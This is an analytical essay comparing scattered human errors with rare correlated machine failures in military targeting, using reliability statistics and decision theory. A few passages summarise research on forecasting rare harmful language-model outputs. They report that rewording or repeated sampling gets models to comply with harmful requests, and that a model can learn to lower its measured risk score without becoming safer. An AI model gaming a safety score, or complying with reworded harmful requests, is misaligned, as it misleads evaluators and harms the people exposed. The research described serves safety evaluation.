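The 275 million miles are a minimum because they assume no deaths. Estimating a death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, since the relative uncertainty of a count *x* is 1.96/√*x*. At the human rate, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles. Showing that self-driving cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles, and a test of that length would have only a 50% chance of succeeding. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) concludes that it may be impossible to gauge safety accurately until many such cars are on the roads. Waymo has since driven about 270 million miles, but it kept updating its software, so those miles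 are evidence about a series of software versions rather than a single one.

### Why weapons are harder to test

The rule of three applies only when trials are independent. Three million targeting decisions made in one summer exercise don't include any made in snow, so testers would miss a fault that appears only in snow, however many decisions they added from that exercise.

A shared fault makes this worse because it counts as one event no matter how many decisions it spoils. In the earlier example of 10,000 decisions per run, a hundred runs contain a million decisions but only a hundred chances to observe the shared fault. The table shows what an army could conclude if no run had the fault.

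| Clean runs | Precision of the usual 2% error rate, in percentage points | Highest plausible chance of a shared fault per run | Highest plausible expected harm per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±0.05 | 9.5% | 1,131 units |
| 100 | ±0.03 | 3.0% | 489 units |
| 300 | ±0.02 | 1.0% | 297 units |
| 1,000 | ±0.01 | 0.3% | 229 units |

The people cause 500 units of expected harm per run, and the machine causes less only if the chance of a shared fault is below 3.06%. Even though the army knows the machine's usual error rate almost exactly, 100 clean runs are just enough to show that the machine does less harm on average. If one of those runs were bad, the army would need about 155 runs in total to show this. If 10,000 simultaneous errors did three times the damage of the same number of scattered errors, the army would need about 300 clean runs.

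Software also changes between tests. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can add a fault worse than the one it removes. They see no way to gain confidence in the repair except another long period without failure. If an army completes 300 test runs without failure, updates the software and completes 30 more, it can rely fully only on the last 30, unless it can show that the update changed nothing important.

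A run of trials without failures puts an upper limit on the likely failure rate only under conditions like those tested. An adversary tries to create different conditions, as attackers did against the Go program KataGo.

### The limits of testing

Engineers of flight software faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that limit, it would run for about ten billion hours between failures. Testers who ran 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and a single failure would still give only a rough estimate. This calculation assumes that the chance of failure per input stays constant, and testing would take even longer if it varied during a flight.

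Testers can also extrapolate reliability from the faults they find and remove. In one program that Butler and Finelli examine, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years at normal running speed. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command and control system, where almost twelve times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times as long.

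Engineers also cannot avoid the problem by relying on two programs. If each fails once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in ten billion hours. But if they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would still probably include no joint failure. The engineers might then assume independence and overstate the system's safety a thousandfold.

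Littlewood and Strigini also ask what testers should believe after a clean record. For an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate, they calculate the chance that a system that has run for a time *t*₀ without failure will last for a further time *t*:

chance of no failure = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 100 clean runs, this observer would give even odds that a shared fault will appear in the next 100. The chance of one in the next run alone is 1/101, which puts the best guess for the machine's expected harm at about 297 units. The rule of three, applied to the same record, gives a cautious upper limit of 489 units.

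Stronger prior beliefs would improve the best guess, but the army would have to justify them, and a supplier's good record provides less support than it seems to. If ten earlier products all met their targets, an observer who started out knowing nothing about the supplier would give the next product an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its target, which leaves about an 8% chance that it won't.

Cheaper computing has since made much longer simulated tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini accept this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their earlier article, but they say doubt then shifts to whether the simulator and the method for judging answers can be trusted. They also deny having set a fixed limit on what anyone can prove, and say the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

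### Forecasting failures that haven't happened

A count of failures ignores how close the other trials came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used that information by measuring how likely each query in a set was to produce a dangerous answer, such as instructions for making a toxic gas, even when the model nearly always refused. Many of these researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they tested.

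If *p* is that probability for one query, they give the query a score of ψ = −ln(−ln *p*). They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

ln(share of queries that score above ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries produces a dangerous answer once in 10⁸ tries, and the riskiest of 1,000 once in 10⁴. The exponent has halved, and if the straight-line trend continues, it will halve again with each tenfold increase in queries. Testers who had not seen a serious failure could then forecast that the riskiest of 10,000 queries would produce a dangerous answer once in 10² tries, and the riskiest of 100,000 once in ten.

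When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and about a third were too low. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer.

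The method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries and that nobody adapts them to the model. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) add in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the straight line must continue beyond the data and that the test must include the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. They tried the method on real messages to chatbots marked as toxic, and measured how likely each model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 messages to forecast the worst of 2,050, and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

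In another of their experiments, an especially dangerous kind of prompt made up 0.32% of the total. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, in which case the line described only the ordinary prompts. A set of 891 usually contained at least one. ERRORQUAKE's forecasts from easy questions to hard ones also failed. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that even a tiny difference between test and real conditions can produce an arbitrarily large error in the forecast if the system is used often enough. This is the most serious objection to using the method for weapons, because enemies look for such differences.

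Their remedy is to train the model until its failures follow the line. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. On the toxic messages, a gentler version of the training reduced the error by a factor of only 3.2. The largest model they trained was far smaller than today's leading systems. They also warn that a model can learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer.

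Random variation in a model's answers makes testing harder still, since one safe answer doesn't show that the next will be safe. Cummings considers generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons partly for this reason. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but it complied with 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts.

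Angell and colleagues reduce the number of attempts needed by sampling from an altered, less safe copy of the model and correcting for the alteration. If the copy gives a harmful answer half the time, and each of those answers is 5,000 times less likely in the original, the original gives a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts. Five hundred samples from the copy would be enough to estimate this rate, while 500 from the original would probably contain no harmful answer. In their tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple counting. It requires access to the model's internal parameters and a reliable automatic way to identify harmful answers.

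They also found that rewording a request could change the risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%. They report good forecasts for requests left out of the test, but they chose these at random from the reworded requests, so most were versions of requests already in the test. The forecasts may not hold for a new kind of attack that resembles nothing in the test.

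### How well do we know people's rare errors?

Critics of machines should have to meet the same standard. They can do so for driving, because the United States had 32,719 road deaths in 2013, enough that chance alone makes the human death rate uncertain by only about 1%. No comparable record exists for soldiers who choose targets.

Nuclear warnings are the most extreme case. People rejected the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, but three cases are too few to rule out, at 95% confidence, that people would believe such an alarm up to 63% of the time. Two rival states have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and about 77 years without an accidental nuclear war show only that the yearly chance is below about 4%. Because of the survivorship bias described earlier, even that limit makes people look more reliable than the record justifies.

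Evidence about human decisions in earlier wars keeps some of its value because people change slowly, whereas the way a machine makes decisions can change overnight. The decisions of a thousand soldiers are also closer to independent trials than those of a thousand copies of one program. But soldiers' working conditions can change quickly, for instance when a tool like Maven cuts the time they spend on each target.

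Shared mistakes are as hard to count in people as in machines. Suppose an army tests people and a machine in 30 runs each, and nothing unusual happens. A false report that misleads half the people could still occur in up to 9.5% of runs, so the people's expected harm could be from 500 to 951 units, while the machine's could be from 200 to 1,131. Because these ranges overlap, the test can't show which is safer.

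### When neither tail is known

When no one can show whether the machine or people have the higher risk of catastrophic error, who gets to decide depends on who has the burden of proof. People keep the decision if the army must show that the machine's risk is lower, and the machine gets it if critics must show that the machine's risk is higher. The right choice under unknown probabilities depends on the decision rule used, but an army can also make the unknown probability matter less.

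If a supervisor or an automatic halt stops a faulty machine after 500 decisions, as in the earlier example, the machine does less expected harm than people unless the chance of a shared fault exceeds 39%. Seven clean runs are enough to show that the chance is no higher than that. Limits on ammunition, area and time have a similar effect. An army could start with small deployments, where a failure does little damage, and expand them as the clean record grows. Kalra and Paddock likewise want rules for driverless cars that change as evidence comes in.

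With this approach, testers have to show that the halt is reliable, which is much easier than showing that the machine is. They don't have to wait for a rare fault because they can plant faults. If the halt works in 300 independent trials with planted faults, it fails less than about 1% of the time on faults of that kind. But testers still can't measure how closely the planted faults resemble the one that will occur in war.

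## When a lower average is worth accepting

Even an army that knew every probability exactly would need a rule for choosing between people who make many scattered mistakes and a machine that in rare cases makes thousands at once. In the earlier example of 10,000 decisions per run, people cause about 500 units of harm in every run. The machine causes about 200 units in 99 runs out of 100, and 10,000 in the remaining one. Serious decision rules lead to different choices here because they give that one bad run different weights.

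### Rules for known probabilities

The machine's expected harm is 298 units and the human's is 500, so minimising expected harm, the standard rule in AI design, favours the machine. The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022) notes in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that a leading AI textbook defines a rational agent as one that maximises the expected value of its performance measure. Such an agent is risk neutral, so it treats a certain loss of 100 lives and a 1% chance of losing 10,000 as equally bad.

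Someone who accepts this rule can still give disasters extra weight by arguing that harm grows faster than the number of errors. For example, if harm grows as the square of the number of errors, twice as many errors do four times the harm. Average harm is then about 0.25 million (500²) for people and about 1.04 million (0.99 × 200² + 0.01 × 10,000²) for the machine, so the army should choose people. Squaring is a strong assumption, but people become the better choice at a power of only about 1.43, where doubling the errors multiplies the harm by about 2.7.

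Banks and investors often judge a risk by its worst outcomes. One measure they use is value at risk, the level of harm that a run has only a given small chance of exceeding. At a 5% chance, value at risk is about 500 units for people and 200 for the machine. The machine looks better because its fault has a probability of 1%, which puts it beyond the cut-off. It would look just as good if the fault caused a million units of harm. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, proves that choosing by value at risk is the same as preparing for the worst case within a well-chosen set of circumstances that covers 95% of the probability, so by choosing this way the army ignores the other 5%.

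Conditional value at risk (CVaR) corrects this by averaging the harm in the worst share of runs, so it also depends on how bad those runs are. The definition goes back to Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*. If *L* is the harm in a run and τ is the share of runs that matters, then

CVaR = the minimum over *v* of { *v* + E[max(*L* − *v*, 0)] / τ }

For the machine and the worst 10% of runs, the minimum is at *v* = 200. Harm above 200 averages 0.01 × 9,800 = 98 units, so CVaR is 200 + 98/0.1 = 1,180. Averaging the worst ten runs out of a hundred gives the same answer, since one causes 10,000 units of harm and nine cause 200 each. The figure for people is still about 500, so this rule favours them. For any share τ of 1% or more, the machine's CVaR is 200 + 98/τ, which exceeds 500 only if τ is below about 33%. An army that uses CVaR should therefore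 choose people only if it looks at roughly the worst third of runs or less. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the theory to losses that, as here, take only a few values.

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a more general rule. According to Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, a rational choice depends on how good the outcomes are, how likely they are, and how much the person cares about the worse and better ends of the range. Her risk-weighted expected utility starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function *r* of the probability of getting at least that much:

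REU = *u*₁ + Σ *r*(probability of at least *u*ᵢ) × (*u*ᵢ − *u*ᵢ₋₁)

If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², an uncertain improvement gets less weight than its probability. Buchak's example is a choice between a stable job worth 4 and a start-up worth at least 1, with an 80% chance of 3 more, a 30% chance of a further 2 and a 1% chance of a further 1. The start-up's expected utility is 4.01, slightly more than the stable job's. With squared weights, the start-up's value falls to 3.10, so the stable job is clearly better.

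The machine remains the better choice under the same rule. Its worst outcome is −10,000, and it has a 99% chance of doing 9,800 better, so its value is −10,000 + 0.99² × 9,800 = −395, compared with −500 for people. People become the better choice only if the exponent is above about 3.1. When the exponent is a whole number, the rule gives the expected result of the worst of that many independent runs. An army following this form of Buchak's rule would therefore prefer people only if it judged each decider by the worst of at least four runs.

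CVaR and Buchak's rule both work as if the fault were more likely than it is. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) explain in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* that CVaR equals the highest expected harm possible when outcomes can be made up to 1/τ times as likely. Looking at the worst 10% of runs therefore treats a 1% fault as a 10% fault. Buchak's squared weight treats it as 1.99% likely. Under either rule, people become the better choice when the inflated probability passes 3.06%, the break-even point for expected harm. Buchak would say that the person still knows the probability is 1%, but cares more about what happens in the worse cases.

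Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed and the philosopher John Rawls applied to justice, compares only the worst possible outcomes. It rates people and the machine equally, because either could get all 10,000 decisions wrong. If people's errors are independent, the probability that they get every decision wrong is about 1 in 10^13,000, but maximin ignores probability. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, develops a version that gives priority to the worst outcomes but still counts improvements elsewhere, by letting the weight at the bottom of Buchak's scale become infinite.

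| Rule | People | Machine | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 500 | 298 | Machine |
| Expected squared harm | 0.25 million | 1.04 million | People |
| Value at risk, 5% | 500 | 200 | Machine |
| CVaR, worst half of runs | 500 | 396 | Machine |
| CVaR, worst tenth of runs | 500 | 1,180 | People |
| Buchak's rule, exponent 2 (as harm) | 500 | 395 | Machine |
| Buchak's rule, exponent 4 (as harm) | 500 | 586 | People |
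| Maximin | 10,000 | 10,000 | Neither |

Except in the last row, the table ignores the small chance variation around 500 and 200.

### Rules for an unknown probability

In practice the army may know only that the chance of a shared fault is between 0.1% and 5% per run. The machine's expected harm is 200 units plus 9,800 times that chance, so it could be from 210 to 690 units.

One cautious rule compares the highest expected harm that each option could have and picks the option where it is lowest. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this rule its best-known justification in 1989. It favours people, whose highest expected harm is 500, compared with 690 for the AI. The drawback is that only the upper limit matters, so if one adviser insists that the chance could be 5% and everyone else thinks it is 0.1%, that one adviser determines the choice.

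Minimax regret, a rule proposed by the statistician Leonard Savage, compares each option with the one that would have been best in hindsight. If the army chooses people and the chance of a fault is 0.1%, it has caused 290 more units of harm than the machine would have. If it chooses the machine and the chance is 5%, it has caused 190 more units than people would have. The machine has the smaller maximum regret, so the rule selects it. The rule gives equal weight to victims of the machine and victims whom the army could have spared by using it. If the upper limit on the chance of a fault rises above about 6%, the rule selects people instead.

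A third approach is to treat every value in the range as equally likely. The average chance of a fault is then 2.55%, and the machine's expected harm is about 450 units. This again favors the machine, but the army would have to defend its choice to weight the values equally.

The two cautious rules also require different amounts of testing. Suppose the army uses the rule of three to set its upper limit and takes zero as its lower limit. Comparing the highest expected harms then requires the roughly 100 clean runs calculated earlier, while minimax regret requires 48.

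Löhr and colleagues combine the two kinds of caution. They take every probability that is plausible given the evidence, and guard against the worst part of the distribution under each. In the example, an army sure that the fault probability was 0.1% would choose people only if it considered just the worst 3.3% of runs or a smaller share. An army that couldn't rule out a fault probability of 5% would choose people whatever share it considered. Löhr and colleagues report that their method avoided catastrophic decisions with little loss of average performance, though none of the tests they summarise was military.

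The rules are even harder to meet if war may differ from the tests. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (Pariente and Indelman, 2025) proves a limit on how much CVaR can rise when one distribution replaces another. Suppose every test run causes 200 units of harm and the worst possible run causes 10,000. If the probability of exceeding any given level of harm is at most one percentage point higher in war than in the tests, the average over the worst tenth of runs can reach 1,180 units. To keep that average below the people's 500, the army would have to justify a gap of no more than 0.3 points, which is hard to do for an enemy it hasn't fought yet.

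### What choosing people costs

If one unit of harm is one death, choosing people over the machine causes 202 more deaths per run on average. In 99 runs out of 100, people kill 300 more than the machine would have, and in the remaining run they kill 9,500 fewer. Averaged over all runs, the army accepts 297 extra deaths in ordinary runs to avoid 95 in disasters, or about three extra deaths for every one it avoids.

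The choice also looks different to a civilian who might become a victim. If each decision concerns a different person, that person's chance of suffering from an error is 5% with people and 2.98% with the machine. Because he cares only about whether he is hit, he should prefer the machine whatever his attitude to risk. Any decision rule that respects stochastic dominance, the principle that a better chance of a better result is preferable, favors the machine here. Easwaran cites an argument that stochastic dominance may be the only principle all reasonable decision theories share.

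An argument for leaving the decisions to people must therefore rest on something other than each person's own chance of survival. A mass failure could overwhelm hospitals or lead to a wider war, and a civilian has reason to fear these consequences even if he survives the failure. But anyone who makes this argument has to show that they would follow. The fact that the deaths happen together isn't enough to justify his higher risk.

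### Does the machine win in the long run?

Supporters of the machine can reply that an army makes many runs, and averages become more reliable with more runs. If faults in different runs are independent, the machine causes more total harm than people only if more than 3.06% of its runs have a fault.

| Number of runs | Chance that the machine does more total harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
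| 30 | 26% |
| 100 | 1.8% |
| 300 | 0.1% |

The chance that the machine comes out behind rises at first as the number of runs grows, because a single fault outweighs the savings from up to 32 runs. The machine is almost certain to come out ahead only over a long series, and a short war may not include enough runs.

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson warned against relying on such near-certainty. He had offered colleagues a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One refused a single toss but said he would accept a hundred. Samuelson proved that these choices are inconsistent with expected utility if the colleague would refuse the single toss at every level of wealth he might reach. He would then refuse the last toss whatever had happened before it, so he should prefer 99 tosses to 100. The same reasoning applies to the 99th toss, and so on back to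 the first.

This proof holds even when a gain is nearly certain, because the colleague's possible total loss grows with the number of bets. Samuelson also rejected the rule of choosing the option more likely to leave you better off. That rule would favour a machine that spared one victim in each of 99 runs and killed a million people in the hundredth. It can also rank options in a circle, with the first above the second, the second above the third and the third above the first.

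Whether Samuelson's theorem applies to the army depends on how the army values harm. If each additional unit of harm counts 0.03% more than the one before, however much harm has already occurred, the army prefers people for one run and for any number of independent runs, as the theorem implies.

By contrast, an army that squares the total harm of the whole series prefers people for up to five runs and the machine for six or more. After about 1,950 units of harm, the machine is the better choice even for a single run, so the theorem's condition no longer holds. Samuelson acknowledged this kind of exception in a footnote. In *Samuelson’s Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* (2024), Whelan credits Ross's *Adding Risks* (1999), among others, with examples of people who maximise expected utility and consistently accept a long series of bets that they would refuse one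 at a time.

Buchak's rule produces a similar reversal. With an exponent of 5, it values one run by the machine as equivalent to 680 units of harm, which favors people. When the same rule is applied to the total harm from 100 independent runs, the machine's figure falls to about 418 units per run, which favors the machine. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, turns this into a general objection to Buchak. If rational people evaluate whole courses of action instead of single choices, Buchak's theory recommends roughly the same choices as expected utility theory. Anyone who uses Buchak's theory to defend human control must therefore explain why the army should judge each run on its own.

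One good explanation is that the runs aren't independent. If the same enemy jamming triggers the same software flaw every time, a hundred runs may contain either no faults or a hundred. The chance of disaster is then still 1%, but the total harm is a hundred times that of one run, so the long series provides no protection.

Another reason to accept a lower average is that a disaster may leave no later decisions in which the machine's better average could make up for it, as when a failure can start a nuclear war.

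Samuelson recommended subdividing risks instead of adding more of them, so his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $1 against $2. Similarly, an army could divide the 10,000 decisions among 100 systems that each make 100, with an independent 1% chance of a fault in each system. Expected harm would still be 298 units, but expected squared harm would fall from 1.04 million to about 0.1 million, well below the 0.25 million for people. A hundred copies of one program wouldn't achieve this, and the experiments on separately written programs suggest that a hundred different programs might not fully achieve it either.

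### Whose attitude to risk should count?

A soldier who refuses a gamble with other people's lives seems neither irrational nor immoral. It is less clear that a defence ministry should build that refusal into 10,000 weapons. In what Thoma calls the moral proxy problem, designers have to decide whether a machine acts on behalf of the individual who would otherwise have made the decision or the authority that controls all the machines.

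In one of her examples, a rescue centre can either save one person for certain at one accident or take a 50% chance of saving three at another. Many people would choose the certain rescue. But if an authority sets the policy for a hundred independent cases like this, the safe choice saves 100 people, while the gamble saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. It seems unreasonable for the authority to refuse the gamble.

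Her other example is closer to targeting. A self-driving car that stays in its lane has a 0.3% chance of killing a pedestrian, and one that changes lanes has a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. A driver might stay in lane to rule out killing two people. But over 100,000 independent cases, staying in lane kills about 300 people and changing lanes kills about 200, with only about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250.

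Thoma sees drawbacks to both approaches. If designers imitate the cautious driver, their fleet will almost certainly kill more people. If they adopt the authority's view, the car will make choices its passenger would have rejected, and companies or governments will gain control over decisions they used to leave to individuals. She thinks reasonable disagreement about risk gives some support to the individual's view, but she doesn't claim to settle the matter.

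For weapons, the authority's view seems to fit better. A ministry chooses the software, buys the copies and is responsible for their combined results. A soldier has only a weak claim to follow his own attitude to risk when most of the lives at stake are other people's. This might appear to settle the argument in favour of risk neutrality, and therefore of the machine.

But Thoma makes clear that her argument depends on the outcomes being independent. If one sensor fault decided all 100,000 lane changes together, changing lanes would carry a 0.1% chance of killing 200,000 people. The authority would then face the same gamble as the driver, with 100,000 times as many lives at stake, and could no longer say that its policy will almost certainly turn out better. When faults are shared, the authority therefore has much of the individual's reason for caution. It also has a reason the individual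 lacks, because only the authority can see or control the total.

### Conditions for the trade

The case for accepting a lower average doesn't have to rest on an unusual attitude to risk. It can rest on expected harm alone if errors do more damage together than apart. Let *m* be the harm done by one error in a mass failure, compared with the same error on its own. People do less expected harm than the machine if

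*m* × (machine's errors in mass failures − people's errors in mass failures) > people's ordinary errors − machine's ordinary errors

All four quantities are averages per run. In the basic example, the machine makes 100 errors per run in mass failures (0.01 × 10,000) and 198 ordinary ones. People make 500 ordinary errors and none in mass failures. The inequality becomes 100*m* > 302, which gives the multiplier of about 3 mentioned earlier. Changes to the example alter this figure considerably:

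| Situation | Value of *m* above which people are better |
|---|---|
| Only the machine has mass failures | 3.0 |
| In 1% of runs, a false report also misleads half the people | 6.3 |
| Someone or something stops the faulty machine after 500 decisions | 31 |
| The false report misleads all the people whenever the machine fails | None |
| The machine has the same average but errs independently | None |

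The first condition is that harm grows faster than the number of errors, as it would if a mass failure started a war. No general figure for *m* exists, so the army has to argue for one from the consequences it expects in a particular setting.

Irreversibility is one reason for a high *m*, because a society can repair some kinds of damage if it has the time and people. It also affects when to decide. An army that keeps using people for another year accepts more deaths from ordinary errors in the meantime, but it can still switch to the machine later, whereas an army that suffers the disaster can't undo it.

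The machine's errors must also be correlated. As the last row of the table shows, if the errors are independent, even severe ones are no reason to keep people unless they are frequent enough to make the machine's expected harm greater than people's. The evidence is better on how similar models' errors are than on how likely a mass failure is.

A lower average is worth accepting only if people make the disaster less likely or less severe. If they see the same false data as the AI, or have only 45 seconds per target, they add their ordinary mistakes and do little to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Defenders of human control are more likely to assume this condition without testing it than any other.

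Finally, a less burdensome safeguard should not be able to do the same job. Stopping the faulty machine after 500 decisions changes the result under nearly every rule. The machine's expected squared harm falls to about 49,000, far below the people's 250,000. Buchak's rule would favor people only with an exponent above about 49, and CVaR would favor them only if the army looked at about the worst 2.5% of runs or less. A person may still have to press the stop button, but that is much less burdensome than having people make all 10,000 decisions.

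### Nuclear launch

The decision to launch nuclear weapons comes closest to meeting all these conditions. Harm could grow much faster than the number of errors, because one wrong launch may provoke a full exchange. The result is irreversible and could end the series of decisions for good. Accepting a lower average also sacrifices little, because the machine's advantage in the example accumulates over 10,000 decisions per run, whereas a nuclear state may go decades without facing a real choice about launching.

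The claim that people reduce the risk is the weak point in this argument. Petrov's doubts and other false alarms that people rejected support it, but there are too few such cases to measure how reliable leaders would be. An officer with ten minutes and one source of data may do little to reduce the risk. A government can help people reduce it by giving them more time and independent sensors, or by deciding in advance not to launch on a warning alone.

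Supporters of automatic retaliation argue that an attack could kill the leaders before they respond, and that an enemy who expects this may be tempted to strike first. Human control carries that risk, but a government can reduce it without letting a machine make the decision, by delegating authority to surviving commanders or by keeping submarines at sea.

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. This commitment was easy for both countries to make, since neither gave up much everyday accuracy. It is a political statement with no means of verification. It also covers only the decision to use the weapons, so each side can still let AI process the warnings its leaders would rely on. If that software produced a convincing false warning of an attack, the human decision could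 be wrong too.

### Missile defence

A ship under missile attack may have less than a minute to respond, so requiring human approval can cause more deaths than it prevents. Suppose that 20 missiles approach. The machine alone stops 18 of them, but a crew that must approve each shot stops only 14. If each missile that gets through kills 20 people, 40 people die when the machine acts alone and 120 die when the crew must approve. To make up for this, approval has to save at least 80 lives in some other way. If its only other benefit is to avoid shooting down an airliner with 290 people on board, it would have to lower the chance of shooting one down by about 28 percentage points per attack.

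On a quiet day, by contrast, when no missiles are coming and the sky is full of civilian aircraft, waiting for human approval adds almost no danger, so even a small reduction in the risk to an airliner justifies it. The right arrangement therefore depends on the ratio of missiles to aircraft, which can change within an hour. The Patriot batteries of 2003 spent most of their time in conditions that favoured human approval.

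A commander could allow automatic fire only during mass attacks and require approval at other times. But if the machine also decides when a mass attack has begun, one false track could both switch on automatic fire and supply the targets. The decision to switch should depend on a separate source, such as another ship's radar. Keeping civilian aircraft out of the area and limiting the number of interceptors the system may fire on its own are safeguards that are cheaper and take less time than having a reviewer for every shot.

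### Single strikes

A wrong drone strike is irreversible for its victims, but one strike rarely meets the other conditions. The harm is limited to what one weapon can do, and ten unrelated wrong strikes are about ten times as bad as one. If testers could show that a machine kills fewer civilians per strike than people do, and that its errors are independent, the risk of rare catastrophic errors would be no reason to prefer people. A person might still be worth keeping because he has information the machine lacks, or because the strike can wait. Simeone's framework allows a system to abstain or defer to a person, and an army can do either in most planned strikes.

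The answer changes when the same software or target list guides a whole campaign. Suppose an army plans 1,000 strikes, and people would choose the wrong target in 5% of them and the machine in 2%. Using people for every choice then leads to 30 more wrong strikes than using the machine. If an outdated database adds another 100 wrong targets, people who rely on it will approve most of those too, so the army accepts the 30 extra errors without getting the protection that human judgement was meant to provide.

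The military would do better to assign people to check the target list, which is the shared source of error. Before the campaign begins, a team could compare a random sample of entries with new images and local records. If 10% of the entries are wrong and the team can recognise a wrong entry when it checks one, a sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one. The commander could then suspend the whole list, which a reviewer of a single strike has no authority to do.
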